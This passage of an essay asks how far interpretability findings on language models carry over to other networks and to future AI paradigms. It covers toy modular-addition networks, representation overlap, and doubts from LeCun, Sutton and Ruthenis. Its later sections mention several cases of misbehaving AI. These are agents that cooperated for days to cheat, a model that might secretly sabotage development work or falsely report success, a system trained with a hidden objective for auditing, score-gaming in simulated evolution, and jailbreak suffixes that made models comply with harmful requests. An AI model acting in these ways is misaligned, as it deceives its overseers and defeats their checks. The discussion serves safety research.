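The neighbour overlap between images and text was small to begin with. Koepke and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.135 between one image network and one language model on the 1,024 Wikipedia images, with k = 10. This means the two networks agreed on an average of 1.35 of an image's ten nearest neighbours. When the team searched for neighbours among 15 million images and captions instead, the overlap fell to 0.008.

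In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, an image network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and both are sensible neighbours. When the number of neighbours compared was kept at 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap remained stable as the collection grew. So the two kinds of network agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

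Shi and colleagues point out that keeping k at 10 in a growing collection changes the question, because the ten nearest items get closer and closer. They enlarged a collection of photographs from 256 to 16,384 and measured how quickly the overlap declined for different pairs of networks. From their median rates, one can calculate how much of the original overlap would be left:

| Pair of networks | Overlap left in a collection 64 times larger |
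|---|---|
| Two Pythia models from different random seeds | 96% |
| Two image networks | 42% |
| An image network and a language model | 9% |
| Unrelated networks | 2% |

This is more useful for the specimen argument than asking whether convergence is happening. The number of pairs is small (4, 10 and 15 in the first three rows), but agreement clearly decreases with distance. Retrained copies match even on fine distinctions, while image networks and text networks match each other mainly on coarse ones.

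It is less clear whether better language models will close the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer fit the upward trend when capability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues for newer models when the captions are clean and informative enough. Both find that pairs of networks trained on different kinds of data remain much less aligned than pairs trained on the same kind. None of these measures concern circuits, so an image network and a language model could represent exactly the same animals as similar and still compute those similarities in unrelated ways.

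### Proteins, genomes and board games

Researchers have also applied interpretability tools to networks that process neither ordinary text nor photographs. Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, and found features for binding sites and structural patterns. Researchers who did the same with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, found features that mark where the coding parts of genes begin and end. A team that included former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik used linear probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself. Kenneth Li and colleagues found a representation of the board in a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When they changed this representation, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

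These results are good evidence that methods for studying language models also work on other networks, but they don't show that those networks share representations or circuits with language models. The AlphaZero results also have a selection problem, because the team probed for concepts taken from human chess.

Evo 2 is a stronger test of the methods than ESM-2 because it is not a pure transformer. But both learn by predicting missing or next symbols in a sequence, as language models do, so they are more like language models than their subject matter suggests. AlphaZero is the least like a language model of the four, since it learned from winning and losing games.

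Comparing representations directly would require matched pairs, such as a protein's sequence and a written account of what the protein does. A low score would be hard to interpret, because most written accounts leave out most of the chemistry. Photo captions also leave out information, though less of it. Koepke and colleagues found that longer descriptions of photographs increased the agreement between images and text, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

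### Brains

To compare networks with brains, researchers usually test whether a network's activations predict a person's brain activity. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) mentions that language models sometimes predict activity in high-level visual areas better than image networks do. A language model that has processed only a caption may thus predict the brain's response to the picture quite well. The paper also finds that agreement between image and language models reflects subtle distinctions people make when judging what belongs together.

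As with CKA, larger networks have an unfair advantage. The prediction is usually a weighted sum of activations, and a model with 4,000 activations gives the researcher 4,000 weights to adjust. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that such flexible fits can inflate scores and fail to identify the networks that really resemble brains. Brain studies also often report the best-matching layer, which favours networks with more layers.

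Even a fair score would apply only to representations. *NeuroAI and Beyond* states that current language models differ significantly from human brains in how they implement their abilities.

### What may be peculiar to language models

Three things set language models apart from most other networks, and each limits what researchers can generalise.

Language models are trained on human text, and people have already decided which things deserve a word, so it is unsurprising that the models' features are often easy to name. A network trained on raw measurements might have features that no word describes. Some of a language model's behaviour also depends on what people write about. For example, the persona account of emergent misalignment couldn't apply to a protein model, because protein sequences contain no characters to imitate. Some of the agreement between image models and language models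 may even reflect human interests rather than reality as a whole, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write.

Text comes in discrete tokens. The circuit in language models that continues repeated text relies on exact repeats, but two patches of a photograph are almost never identical, so such a circuit would be less useful in an image network. DNA and protein sequences have a fixed alphabet, which is one reason to expect networks trained on them to have more in common with language models.

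Language models may be a relatively poor guide to how other networks represent the world, at least for their size, because predicting the next token may be an unusual way to train a network. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that two networks trained separately on images and text will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if both datasets show the same world and training pairs items that relate to the same states of that world. Next-token prediction doesn't pair items in this way. In the paper's experiments, a text network with 109 million parameters, trained with a different objective, had representations more similar to those of image networks than language models 660 times its size did.

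Finally, most of the language models that people use have been trained further to act as assistants. This training doesn't seem to affect every comparison. When Koepke and colleagues left out all models with such training, the recent ones still did not follow the earlier trend. But findings about how an assistant refuses harmful requests or explains its arithmetic to a user don't apply to AlphaZero or Evo 2, which do neither.

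## Would smaller and simpler networks teach more?

Anyone can work out what each of the nine weights in the exclusive-or network does. This suggests that researchers who want to understand trained networks could instead start with ones simple enough to understand completely, and move on to language models much later. Many researchers already study simple networks. Two of the best-known examples are a small transformer that adds numbers and a network so simple that one equation describes its training.

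### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

On a clock, four hours after ten is two, because the count starts again after 12. Modular addition works the same way with any number of hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-block transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The model had about 227,000 weights, and they trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

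The team found that the trained network turns numbers into waves:

1. For each number a, the table of token vectors supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. These are the coordinates of a clock hand that has made k·a/113 turns. The network uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the waves for a and b into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into the matching sine.
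3. The output weights turn these into a score for every possible answer c, which is cos(w(a+b−c)).
4. The network adds up the scores from all five values of k.

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score peaks when c equals a + b on the clock. One wave would be enough to pick out the right answer, but only by a tiny margin. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 instead of 1, because 14 × 8 is 112, which is almost one turn. The other waves widen the gap. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores 1.4.

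Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the table of token vectors, and the rest of the network used five of them. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. The best evidence came from removing parts of the hidden activations. According to the account, the output depends on ten directions in those activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The loss halved when the team removed everything except those directions. Removing only the ten directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

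The account also helped to explain grokking, the delayed learning that two OpenAI researchers had discovered by accident. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on other pairs for about 10,000 passes through the data, then quickly became almost perfect on them. The team checked how well the network would do with the key frequencies alone and found that the waves began to form after about 1,400 passes, so the ability had grown gradually. Training included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. This favoured the waves, because they need smaller weights than a memorised list of answers. The team still had no way to predict when the test score would jump.

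### What later work corrected

Nanda and colleagues knew what went into the feed-forward layer and what came out, but not how the hidden units computed the output from the input, so their claim to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm was too strong.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues then trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours and reported that some used a different algorithm. They named Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 12 and 4. The midpoint of each pair lies towards 2. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. Each sum therefore has its own line through the centre, and the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. This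 fails for opposite numbers such as 12 and 6, whose midpoint is the centre, so the network uses several circles with the numbers in different orders. One network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when Zhong's team left it with a single circle, and 91.4 per cent with three.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out what the hidden units do in Pizza networks. Each unit contributes the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Apart from a factor that is the same for every answer, the exact area is two-thirds of cos(w(a+b−c)), the score that the network has to compute. They also derived a limit on the error, and a computer can check this limit without running the network on every input.

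Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. They downloaded one of Zhong's Clock networks and one of the Pizza networks, and found that the inputs to the hidden units formed the same flat disc of midpoints in both, with two dimensions accounting for over 99 per cent of the variance. They also describe an earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), as showing that all these networks learn one divide-and-conquer algorithm.

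*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles themselves a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. They also appear outside transformers that process symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports waves and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add from pictures.

Several teams needed nearly three years to correct the account of a network with 227,000 weights. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a language model soon, but it is also a good reason to study small networks. Researchers found the mistakes because they could test every input, download each other's networks and train thousands of new ones. Outsiders can't do any of this to check how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

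### Does a language model add the same way?

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, also represents months and weekdays on circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that, to work out the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Someone who knew only the small networks would wrongly guess that it moves around a circle of twelve.

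The evidence comes from activation patching. When the team copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activations from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected total in over 60 per cent of cases, sometimes with an unexplained extra 100, and never gave a month. Even when the model answered a question about months wrongly, it had often computed the right total first.

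The waves did carry over to Llama, however, which represents the total with waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, among others. In one layer, 28 hidden units do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers has the same value at 4, 14 and 24, so it records the last digit, much as one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths does. The team had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal to control the answers through them, so the model may also rely on something else.

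Researchers learned from the small network what kind of feature to look for, but they would have got the algorithm wrong if they had studied only that network.

### A network whose training fits in one equation

Nanda's network is small enough to take apart after training. With a deep linear network, researchers can calculate the course of training itself. Such a network has several layers but no ReLU or other non-linear function. The smallest example has two weights, u and v, and turns an input x into u·v·x. Call the product a, and suppose the correct output is s·x. If the loss is ½(s − a)² and the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

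du/dt = v(s − a) and dv/dt = u(s − a).

If u and v start out equal, they stay equal, so u² and v² are both a. The product changes at the rate v·du/dt + u·dv/dt, which is (u² + v²)(s − a), or

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is tiny, it grows slowly because its growth rate is proportional to its size. From a small starting value ε, it gets halfway to s in about ln(s/ε)/(2s).

Now suppose a network has two such pairs of weights, one for a strong pattern in the data (s = 2) and one for a weak pattern (s = 0.5). Both products start at 0.001:

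| Time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 60% | 1% |
| 3 | 99% | 4% |
| 6 | 100% | 45% |
| 9 | 100% | 94% |

The network learns the strong pattern almost completely before it makes much progress on the weak one. If each pattern had a single weight instead of two, the equation would be da/dt = s − a, and both patterns would be half learned at time 0.69. The stages therefore come from having two layers as well as from the data.

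Simon and colleagues credit Saxe and colleagues with solving the general case in 2014. In a larger linear network, s measures how strongly a combination of inputs predicts a combination of outputs. The patterns separate neatly only if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the task. But non-linear networks often learn in a similar order, with simpler functions before more complex ones.

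This may be one reason an ability can seem to appear suddenly. Someone who looked at the weak pattern at time 3 might conclude that the network will never learn it. But a linear network can't compute exclusive-or, however many layers it has, because a series of multiplications is equivalent to a single one. A linear network can help explain when networks learn things, but it explains very little about the algorithms they learn.

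### A physics of learning

Simon and colleagues want to build a general theory of training from results like this one. They call it learning mechanics, and they give five lines of evidence that it is emerging:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including linear ones.
- Large networks become easier to describe if one imagines them as infinitely wide or deep, much as physicists describe a gas without following every molecule.
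- Some overall quantities follow simple laws, as the loss does in scaling laws.
- Theorists can work out the effects of some training settings separately from the rest of the process.
- Different networks often end up with similar abilities and representations.

One example of a simple law relates the curvature of the loss to the size of the training steps. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is ½λw², where λ is the curvature. A step of size η changes the weight w to (1 − ηλ)w. If λ is above 2/η, then 1 − ηλ is below −1, so w jumps to the other side of the lowest point and ends up further away. With η = 0.1, this happens when λ is above 20. In experiments with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, the curvature rises to about 2/η and hovers there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops rising, but they have no quantitative explanation of why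 it rises in realistic networks.

Another result already saves developers money. The best step size normally falls as a transformer gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again on the large model, which is expensive. Theorists found a way to rescale the weights and steps so that the best step size hardly changes with width. A developer can now find it on a narrow model and use it on a wide one. This is probably the clearest case of a lesson from small networks that holds for large ones, but it concerns how to train a network rather than what the network learns.

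Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. They don't expect their theory to replace interpretability. Nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats in a photograph, so a mathematical theory will have trouble explaining what features mean. Interpretability also gives theorists things to explain, such as why networks that learn arithmetic use waves.

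They also answer the objection that people have looked for such a theory for decades. They reply that there are now far more networks to measure and more researchers to measure them. They concede that the networks theorists understand are very primitive compared with language models, and that building up to language models will take considerable time. In the near term, they hope for theories of small parts of the process, like the one about step sizes.

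### Small language models made for study

Some researchers train language models that are easier to study than ordinary ones. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) uses small transformers trained on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. The paper proves that the lowest loss a model can reach is the unpredictability of the text plus a penalty for ignoring distinctions that affect the next token.

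For example, suppose two situations are equally common, and the next word is "yes" with a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, and otherwise "no". A model that distinguishes the situations has an average loss of 0.33 on that word. A model that doesn't can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If this happens once in 1,000 tokens, ignoring the distinction raises the overall loss by only 0.0004. Dalla Riva predicts that pressure to keep a model simple will first remove distinctions that affect the loss this little, although they may matter to people who use the model. The theorem covers the best possible model, not the one that gradient descent finds. Dalla Riva also says that the small models are "laboratory organisms" and not stand-ins for the largest systems.

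Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's series *Physics of Language Models* goes further and uses invented text. In one study, he and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of people who don't exist. When each person's biography came in only one wording, the models could recite it but mostly couldn't answer questions about it, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. With several rewordings of each biography, they got most answers right. In another study, they found that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight if it sees each fact often enough. A birthday is one day in 365, or about 8.5 bits, so storing it would take a little over four weights. They couldn't have measured this with text from the web, because nobody knows how many facts it contains.

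In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits responsible were on average about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

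But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. A sparse equivalent of Olmo 3's largest model might therefore cost between $275 million and $2.75 billion. Its circuits would also explain only the sparse model, because an ordinary model could behave the same way but use a different algorithm, as the two exclusive-or networks do.

### Why Olah wants the largest models

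Chris Olah has spent years studying small circuits, but he thinks researchers also need to work with the largest models. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, he defended small circuits as an "epistemic foundation" because neural networks are easy to misunderstand and people can objectively check claims about a small part of one. But he estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights, while GPT-3 had 3.5 million times as many.

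More capable networks are worth studying partly because they can contain things nobody would have thought to look for. Olah's team found that the early layers of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, resembled those of other image networks, but its later layers contained neurons unlike any the team had seen before. One responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". CLIP was also trained differently from the other networks, so its size may not be the reason it had these neurons.

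Olah also hopes to find scaling laws for safety, which would let people predict how well a larger model will do what they want before building it. He thinks safety research is always trying to catch up, and that such laws could change this. To find them, researchers would need capable models of several sizes. A network that only adds two numbers wouldn't help, because it can't show unsafe behavior such as giving bad advice.

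Some of the behaviours that researchers most want to explain, such as planning a rhyme, need a fairly capable model. Emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, for example, was much weaker in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-4o.

Methods that work on small networks can also fail on large ones. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work, and their way of tracking progress in training applies only to small networks on one task. Sparse autoencoders can recover features from toy layers, but they did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful prompts in a large model. Failure on a small network would be more informative than success, because researchers have little reason to trust a method on a language model if it gives the wrong answer on a toy network whose features they already know.

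### How to divide the work

The best network to study depends on the question:

| Question | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| In what order does a network learn things? | Linear and other solvable networks |
| Does an interpretability method find the right algorithm? | Small networks whose algorithm is known |
| How does the wording of a text affect what a model can recall? | Small language models trained on invented text |
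| Which algorithm does a language model use for a given task? | That model |
| What unexpected things do capable models do? | The most capable models available |

Subliminal learning, which occurs in both language models and digit classifiers, shows how research on each can help the other. Probably nobody would have thought to train a digit classifier on meaningless outputs if nearly everyone had worked on digit classifiers. The digit classifier research helped in turn, since people might still be looking for a hidden code for "wolf" in the numbers if nearly everyone had worked on language models.

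More mistakes like the one about the Clock will go uncorrected if most effort goes to language models, because few people can check the results. But if most of it goes to small networks, researchers may explain modular addition more and more precisely without learning how the models people use do arithmetic.

Small networks are cheap to train, so they need only a small share of the money. Researchers' time is harder to divide, because corrections like Yip's take as much thought as work on a large model. How much time to spend on small networks depends on how often findings from them hold in other networks. Feucht and colleagues' study is a good example of how to test this, because it takes a specific algorithm from small networks and checks whether a language model uses it. The result was mixed, and one case isn't enough to tell how often findings carry over.

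## Does the case hold if advanced AI is built another way?

Several prominent researchers think that language models won't lead to the most powerful AI. If they are right, the argument for studying language models as the route to that AI fails, and what people learn from these models helps with future AI only as far as it applies to whatever developers build instead.

### Who doubts the route

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to build what he calls world models at his company AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) gives his reasons as of October 2026. He accepts that predicting the next word works well for coding and mathematics, but thinks most information about the physical world is much less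 predictable than language. For example, teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but there are still no fully autonomous cars.

AMI Labs uses an approach called Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, in which a network predicts a summary of what comes next instead of every detail. Given a video of a tree in the wind, the network doesn't have to predict where each leaf will be.

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, objects that language models stop learning when training ends. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that they represent about a quarter of intelligence. He told a conference in July 2026 that they have no goals, so they can't judge whether their behaviour is good, according to 金's *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning", 2026). He has since founded a company to build agents that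 keep learning while people use them. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to come from algorithms more like the brain's. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that over 95 per cent of people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to it. AI researchers in general are more doubtful. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

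The doubters already accept much of the recent progress, so it doesn't settle the matter. Sutton, for example, criticizes models that can't evaluate their own output. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he describes discovery as trying variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He counts Claude Code, a programming agent built on a language model, among the systems capable of true discovery, because it can run a program and see whether it works. Whether such systems can also make discoveries in tasks with no clear test is an open question.

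In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to an older post saying that he regretted using the word "plateau". He points out that chess engines get better with every version but won't take over the world. He expects language models to remain bad at some important things however good they get at others. His position is consistent but hard to test unless he says which tasks they will still fail at. LeCun's examples, such as learning to drive, are easier to test, but an AI could do dangerous or valuable work at a computer without learning to drive.

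"Language models won't lead to AGI" might mean that text is not enough, that predicting the next token is the wrong training signal, or that the transformer is the wrong architecture. LeCun's alternative mainly changes the data and the training signal. The JEPA models that Meta published for images and video are transformers trained by gradient descent, so a lot of what researchers know about trained networks should apply to them.

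Many experiments on language models rely on the weights staying fixed while the model is in use, which would not be true of Sutton's agents. Researchers could still save a copy of an agent and patch its activations, but their explanation of the copy might not fit the agent a few days later, after its weights have changed.

### Nearly no data?

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued that current AI systems provide almost no data on how hard it will be to align AGI. His argument goes roughly like this:

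1. The worry about AGI comes from what we know about humans. People plan in private, pursue goals over long periods and sometimes kill each other over small differences in values. A more capable system of the same kind could outplan everyone.
2. Studies of language models suggest that they don't plot in this way.
3. So language models are not the kind of system that people were worried about.
4. The missing ability also limits what language models can achieve. Developers want to remove that limit, and when they do, the danger will return.

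He compares studying language models to align AGI with studying gorillas' brains to win philosophical debates against humans. He fears that a developer will correctly conclude that current models are safe, later make a small change to the architecture, and not notice that the conclusion depended on the part that changed.

The second step looks weaker now than it did in 2023, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked together for days to cheat. Ruthenis could reply that these are no longer the models he meant. He said language models would stay safe if developers kept the training setup of the time, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning. He also allowed that language models with extra software and slight changes might not count as "mere" language models. But if today's agents are already more than "mere" language models, researchers who study them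 are studying the right kind of system.

One of several objections in the comments on his post was that he treats AGI as a separate category, when what matters is how much dangerous goal-seeking a system needs to reach a given level of ability. Language models turned out to be much easier to direct than they might have been. Any system able to summarise a novel could have had drives of its own, as a chimpanzee does, and worked only for rewards.

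The commenter thought this evidence was 1.5 to 2 times as likely if AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous goal-seeking as if it can't. Someone who previously gave that possibility a 50 per cent chance would then raise it to between 60 and 67 per cent. A ratio of 1 would leave the chance at 50 per cent, so on this estimate the evidence is informative but weak.

Ruthenis replied with a story about a tribe that adopts a puppy from a technologically advanced city. The puppy grows up loyal, so the tribe concludes that the city's rulers must be friendly too. Meanwhile, the city's dictator is ordering the tribe's removal. The commenter answered that this would be a good comparison if language models were only as capable as puppies.

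Others questioned whether humans are any better evidence. Engineers can use an electrical circuit to predict how a spring will move because similar equations govern both. But nobody has shown that whatever makes humans pursue goals will also be present in AGI. And if we generalise from humans, we could just as well start from the fact that most of them care about other people. Ruthenis conceded that both sides had about the same amount of evidence.

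A later reviewer agreed with him that people shouldn't infer from well-behaved models that alignment is easy, because the theories that predict catastrophe from very capable AI also predict roughly the behaviour we see now. But the reviewer thought existing systems very likely have some of the brain's key algorithms, since fairly simple methods do well on so many different tasks.

The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to being reassured about future AI by today's language models than to studying them. Ruthenis himself accepted that studying weaker networks can teach people how to do interpretability, which solutions gradient descent favours and how matrix multiplication can carry out algorithms. The case for studying language models as specimens of trained networks depends on little more than these lessons.

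### What could still help

A post by a participant in a Redwood Research writing programme examines whether alignment research on language models would still reduce existential risk if the first AI able to take over the world were not a language model. The post assumes that this AI is at least as capable as current language models but not wildly superhuman, and that people can train it to do specific things. The AI could be, for example, a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic program, or a system that learns to act before it learns much about the world.

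Some research on language models could apply directly to advanced AI built another way. Tests of behaviour need only inputs and outputs, so researchers could run many of them unchanged. They could also repeat experiments such as training a system to have a hidden objective and asking other teams to find it, which researchers have already done with a language model.

According to the post, one idea from interpretability should also carry over: breaking a system's activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at a time. The main reason is that a general AI doesn't need all its knowledge for any one task. It can repair a bicycle without using its knowledge of Portuguese verbs. This reason doesn't depend on superposition, so the approach could work even on a system that stores each feature separately. If the new system also represents things much as language models do, researchers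 might translate its activations into a language model's and interpret them there. But such agreement is mostly coarse, as the comparisons of image and text networks showed.

Research on language models could also help indirectly, because developers will probably use language models to write code, run experiments and check results while building the new system. A language model that secretly sabotages this work or falsely reports success would make the new system more dangerous. A trustworthy one could help monitor the new system. This argument seems important, but it supports research on making language models trustworthy much more than research on how they add numbers.

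The post names three ways in which the research could fail to help:

- It may depend on quirks of language models. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have developed ways to monitor it. Those methods are of little use on a system that doesn't reason in text.
- The new system may generalise differently. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattering language models might predict nothing about another system's behaviour, even though researchers could run it without changing a word.
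- More reliable language models may help developers build the new system sooner, before anyone has worked out how to make it safe.

Different generalisation is the hardest of these to notice. If a method needs written reasoning and there isn't any, researchers will see at once that it doesn't work. But a questionnaire will still produce a score if a model generalises differently, and researchers won't be able to tell from the score that it has lost its meaning.

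The author was planning to work on language models and wanted to check that the work would stay useful, which gave them some incentive to reach a favourable answer. The post also doesn't discuss whether other research would help more.

### From image classifiers to language models

Deep learning has gone through one large paradigm change since it took off. In the early 2010s, the best-known neural networks classified photographs. A decade later, most attention had moved to transformers that predict text. We can therefore ask how much of what people learned from image classifiers was still useful.

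The finding that single units can respond to unrelated things carried over from image networks to language models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest mention it found to work on image networks by Anh Nguyen and colleagues, and credits Chris Olah's team with making the idea better known in 2017. Such units are still a pervasive challenge in state-of-the-art language models, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

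However, *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that the share of these units in the image network InceptionV1 increases with depth, whereas in transformers the units in the first feed-forward layer are often extreme cases. Someone who had studied only InceptionV1 would have expected to find these units in transformers, but would have looked for them in the later layers rather than the first.

They also seem to serve a purpose that image networks don't need. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) examines how language models recognise phrases such as "social security", whose meaning isn't obvious from the separate words. There are far too many phrases for each to have its own unit. Suppose three units all respond to "social security", and each also responds to other phrases that the other two ignore. A later unit that adds them up gets 3 for "social security" and 1 for any of the other phrases.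 With a bias of −2 and a ReLU, it outputs 1 for "social security" and 0 for the rest. The paper predicts that networks that do this will have large negative biases, and treats their presence as supporting evidence.

Language models, like image classifiers, are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that made language models comply with harmful requests when added to the end of them. In both cases, inputs designed for one network sometimes worked on others. But a word can't be changed imperceptibly the way a picture can, and a person would notice Zou's strings because they looked like gibberish.

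Only some of the methods used on image models carried over to language models. Olah's team could still look for the inputs that activate a unit most. With image models, the team had also generated pictures from scratch by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make a unit more active. Generating text this way is much harder, because pixels can change gradually but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog".

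Engineering ideas carried over too. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, for image classifiers in 2015. Transformers use them throughout, and they form the residual stream that researchers patch.

Knowledge of particular algorithms carried over least. Detectors for edges or floppy ears are of no use to a network that processes text, and Olah said in 2021 that the attention heads in language models were very different from anything in the image networks he had studied. Nobody could have learned from those networks how a language model completes "Aunt Sally" or why bad medical advice can bring out a malicious persona.

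This fits fairly well with a concession Ruthenis made when a commenter brought up early image classifiers. Ruthenis replied that studying them taught people how to examine neural networks, but not which algorithms a language model would use.

The move from image classifiers to language models is only one test of whether findings carry over to a new kind of network. It is an easy test in some respects, because both kinds consist of layers of simple units trained by gradient descent. The architecture and the training signal also changed together, so we can't tell which caused a given difference. And we may overestimate how much carried over, because it is easy to remember the ideas that survived and forget hundreds of papers about image classifiers that nobody needs any more.

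### Three ways the next system could differ

The next change might be larger. The table compares three kinds of change. "No gradient descent" could mean that people or other AI systems write parts of the new system directly, or that developers find the system by trial and selection.

| What might carry over | New architecture | New training signal | No gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding: single units respond to unrelated things | Yes, as in image classifiers | Yes, as in image classifiers | Conjecture: yes, if features outnumber units |
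| Finding: subliminal learning | Yes, as in a digit classifier | Yes, as in a digit classifier | Conjecture: no, because the proof uses gradient descent |
| Finding: a circuit that continues repeated text | Yes, as in Mamba | Conjecture: only if exact repeats help with the task | Conjecture: only if exact repeats help with the task |
| Finding: bad advice brings out a malicious persona | Conjecture: yes | Conjecture: only if it also learns from human text | Conjecture: only if it learns from human text |
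| Method: linear probes | Yes, as in AlphaZero | Yes, as in AlphaZero | Conjecture: yes, if people can read its internal state |
| Method: monitoring written reasoning | Only if the system reasons in text | Only if the system reasons in text | Only if the system reasons in text |
| Question: does it cheat to get a better score? | Yes, people asked it before transformers | Only if a score still guides training | Yes, as in simulated evolution |

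Where the table gives an example, the finding, method or question has already carried over at least once, but it may not do so again. The entries on written reasoning follow from what the method requires. The other entries, mostly in the last column, are conjecture.

The question about cheating carries over best to AI built another way. In a well-known example from simulated evolution, a programmer selected virtual creatures for speed, hoping that they would learn to walk. Some instead evolved into tall towers that moved quickly by falling over. The simulation didn't use gradient descent, but selection still favoured whatever raised a creature's score. Questions like this are easy to carry over because they assume little about the system, but for the same reason their answers give researchers much less detail than a circuit would.

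### How soon a new paradigm might come

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people can't dismiss the risks of AGI just because it may need a new paradigm. He places AI methods on an evolutionary tree, where Claude shares a recent ancestor with other chatbots and more distant ancestors with other deep learning systems. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the human brain is a neural network, and probably deep learning too. He thinks LeCun's approach would diverge only at the branch that led to language models.

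To estimate when the next branch might appear, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. One way to turn this into probabilities is to give a paradigm that has lasted T years a T/(T + x) chance of lasting at least x more. Transformers date from 2017, so T is 9. The chance that nothing equally important replaces them within nine years is 9/18, or 50 per cent. The chance for three years is 9/12, or 75 per cent, so there is a 25 per cent chance that something equally important replaces them in that time. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after a little over five years.

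These numbers are very rough. Each is based on a single interval, and the rule ignores everything people know about current research. An advance as important as the transformer also might not lead to AGI. In response to the worry that the easy discoveries are gone, Alexander points out that there are far more AI researchers now. But he also thinks AI companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling up language models still works, which would delay the next paradigm.

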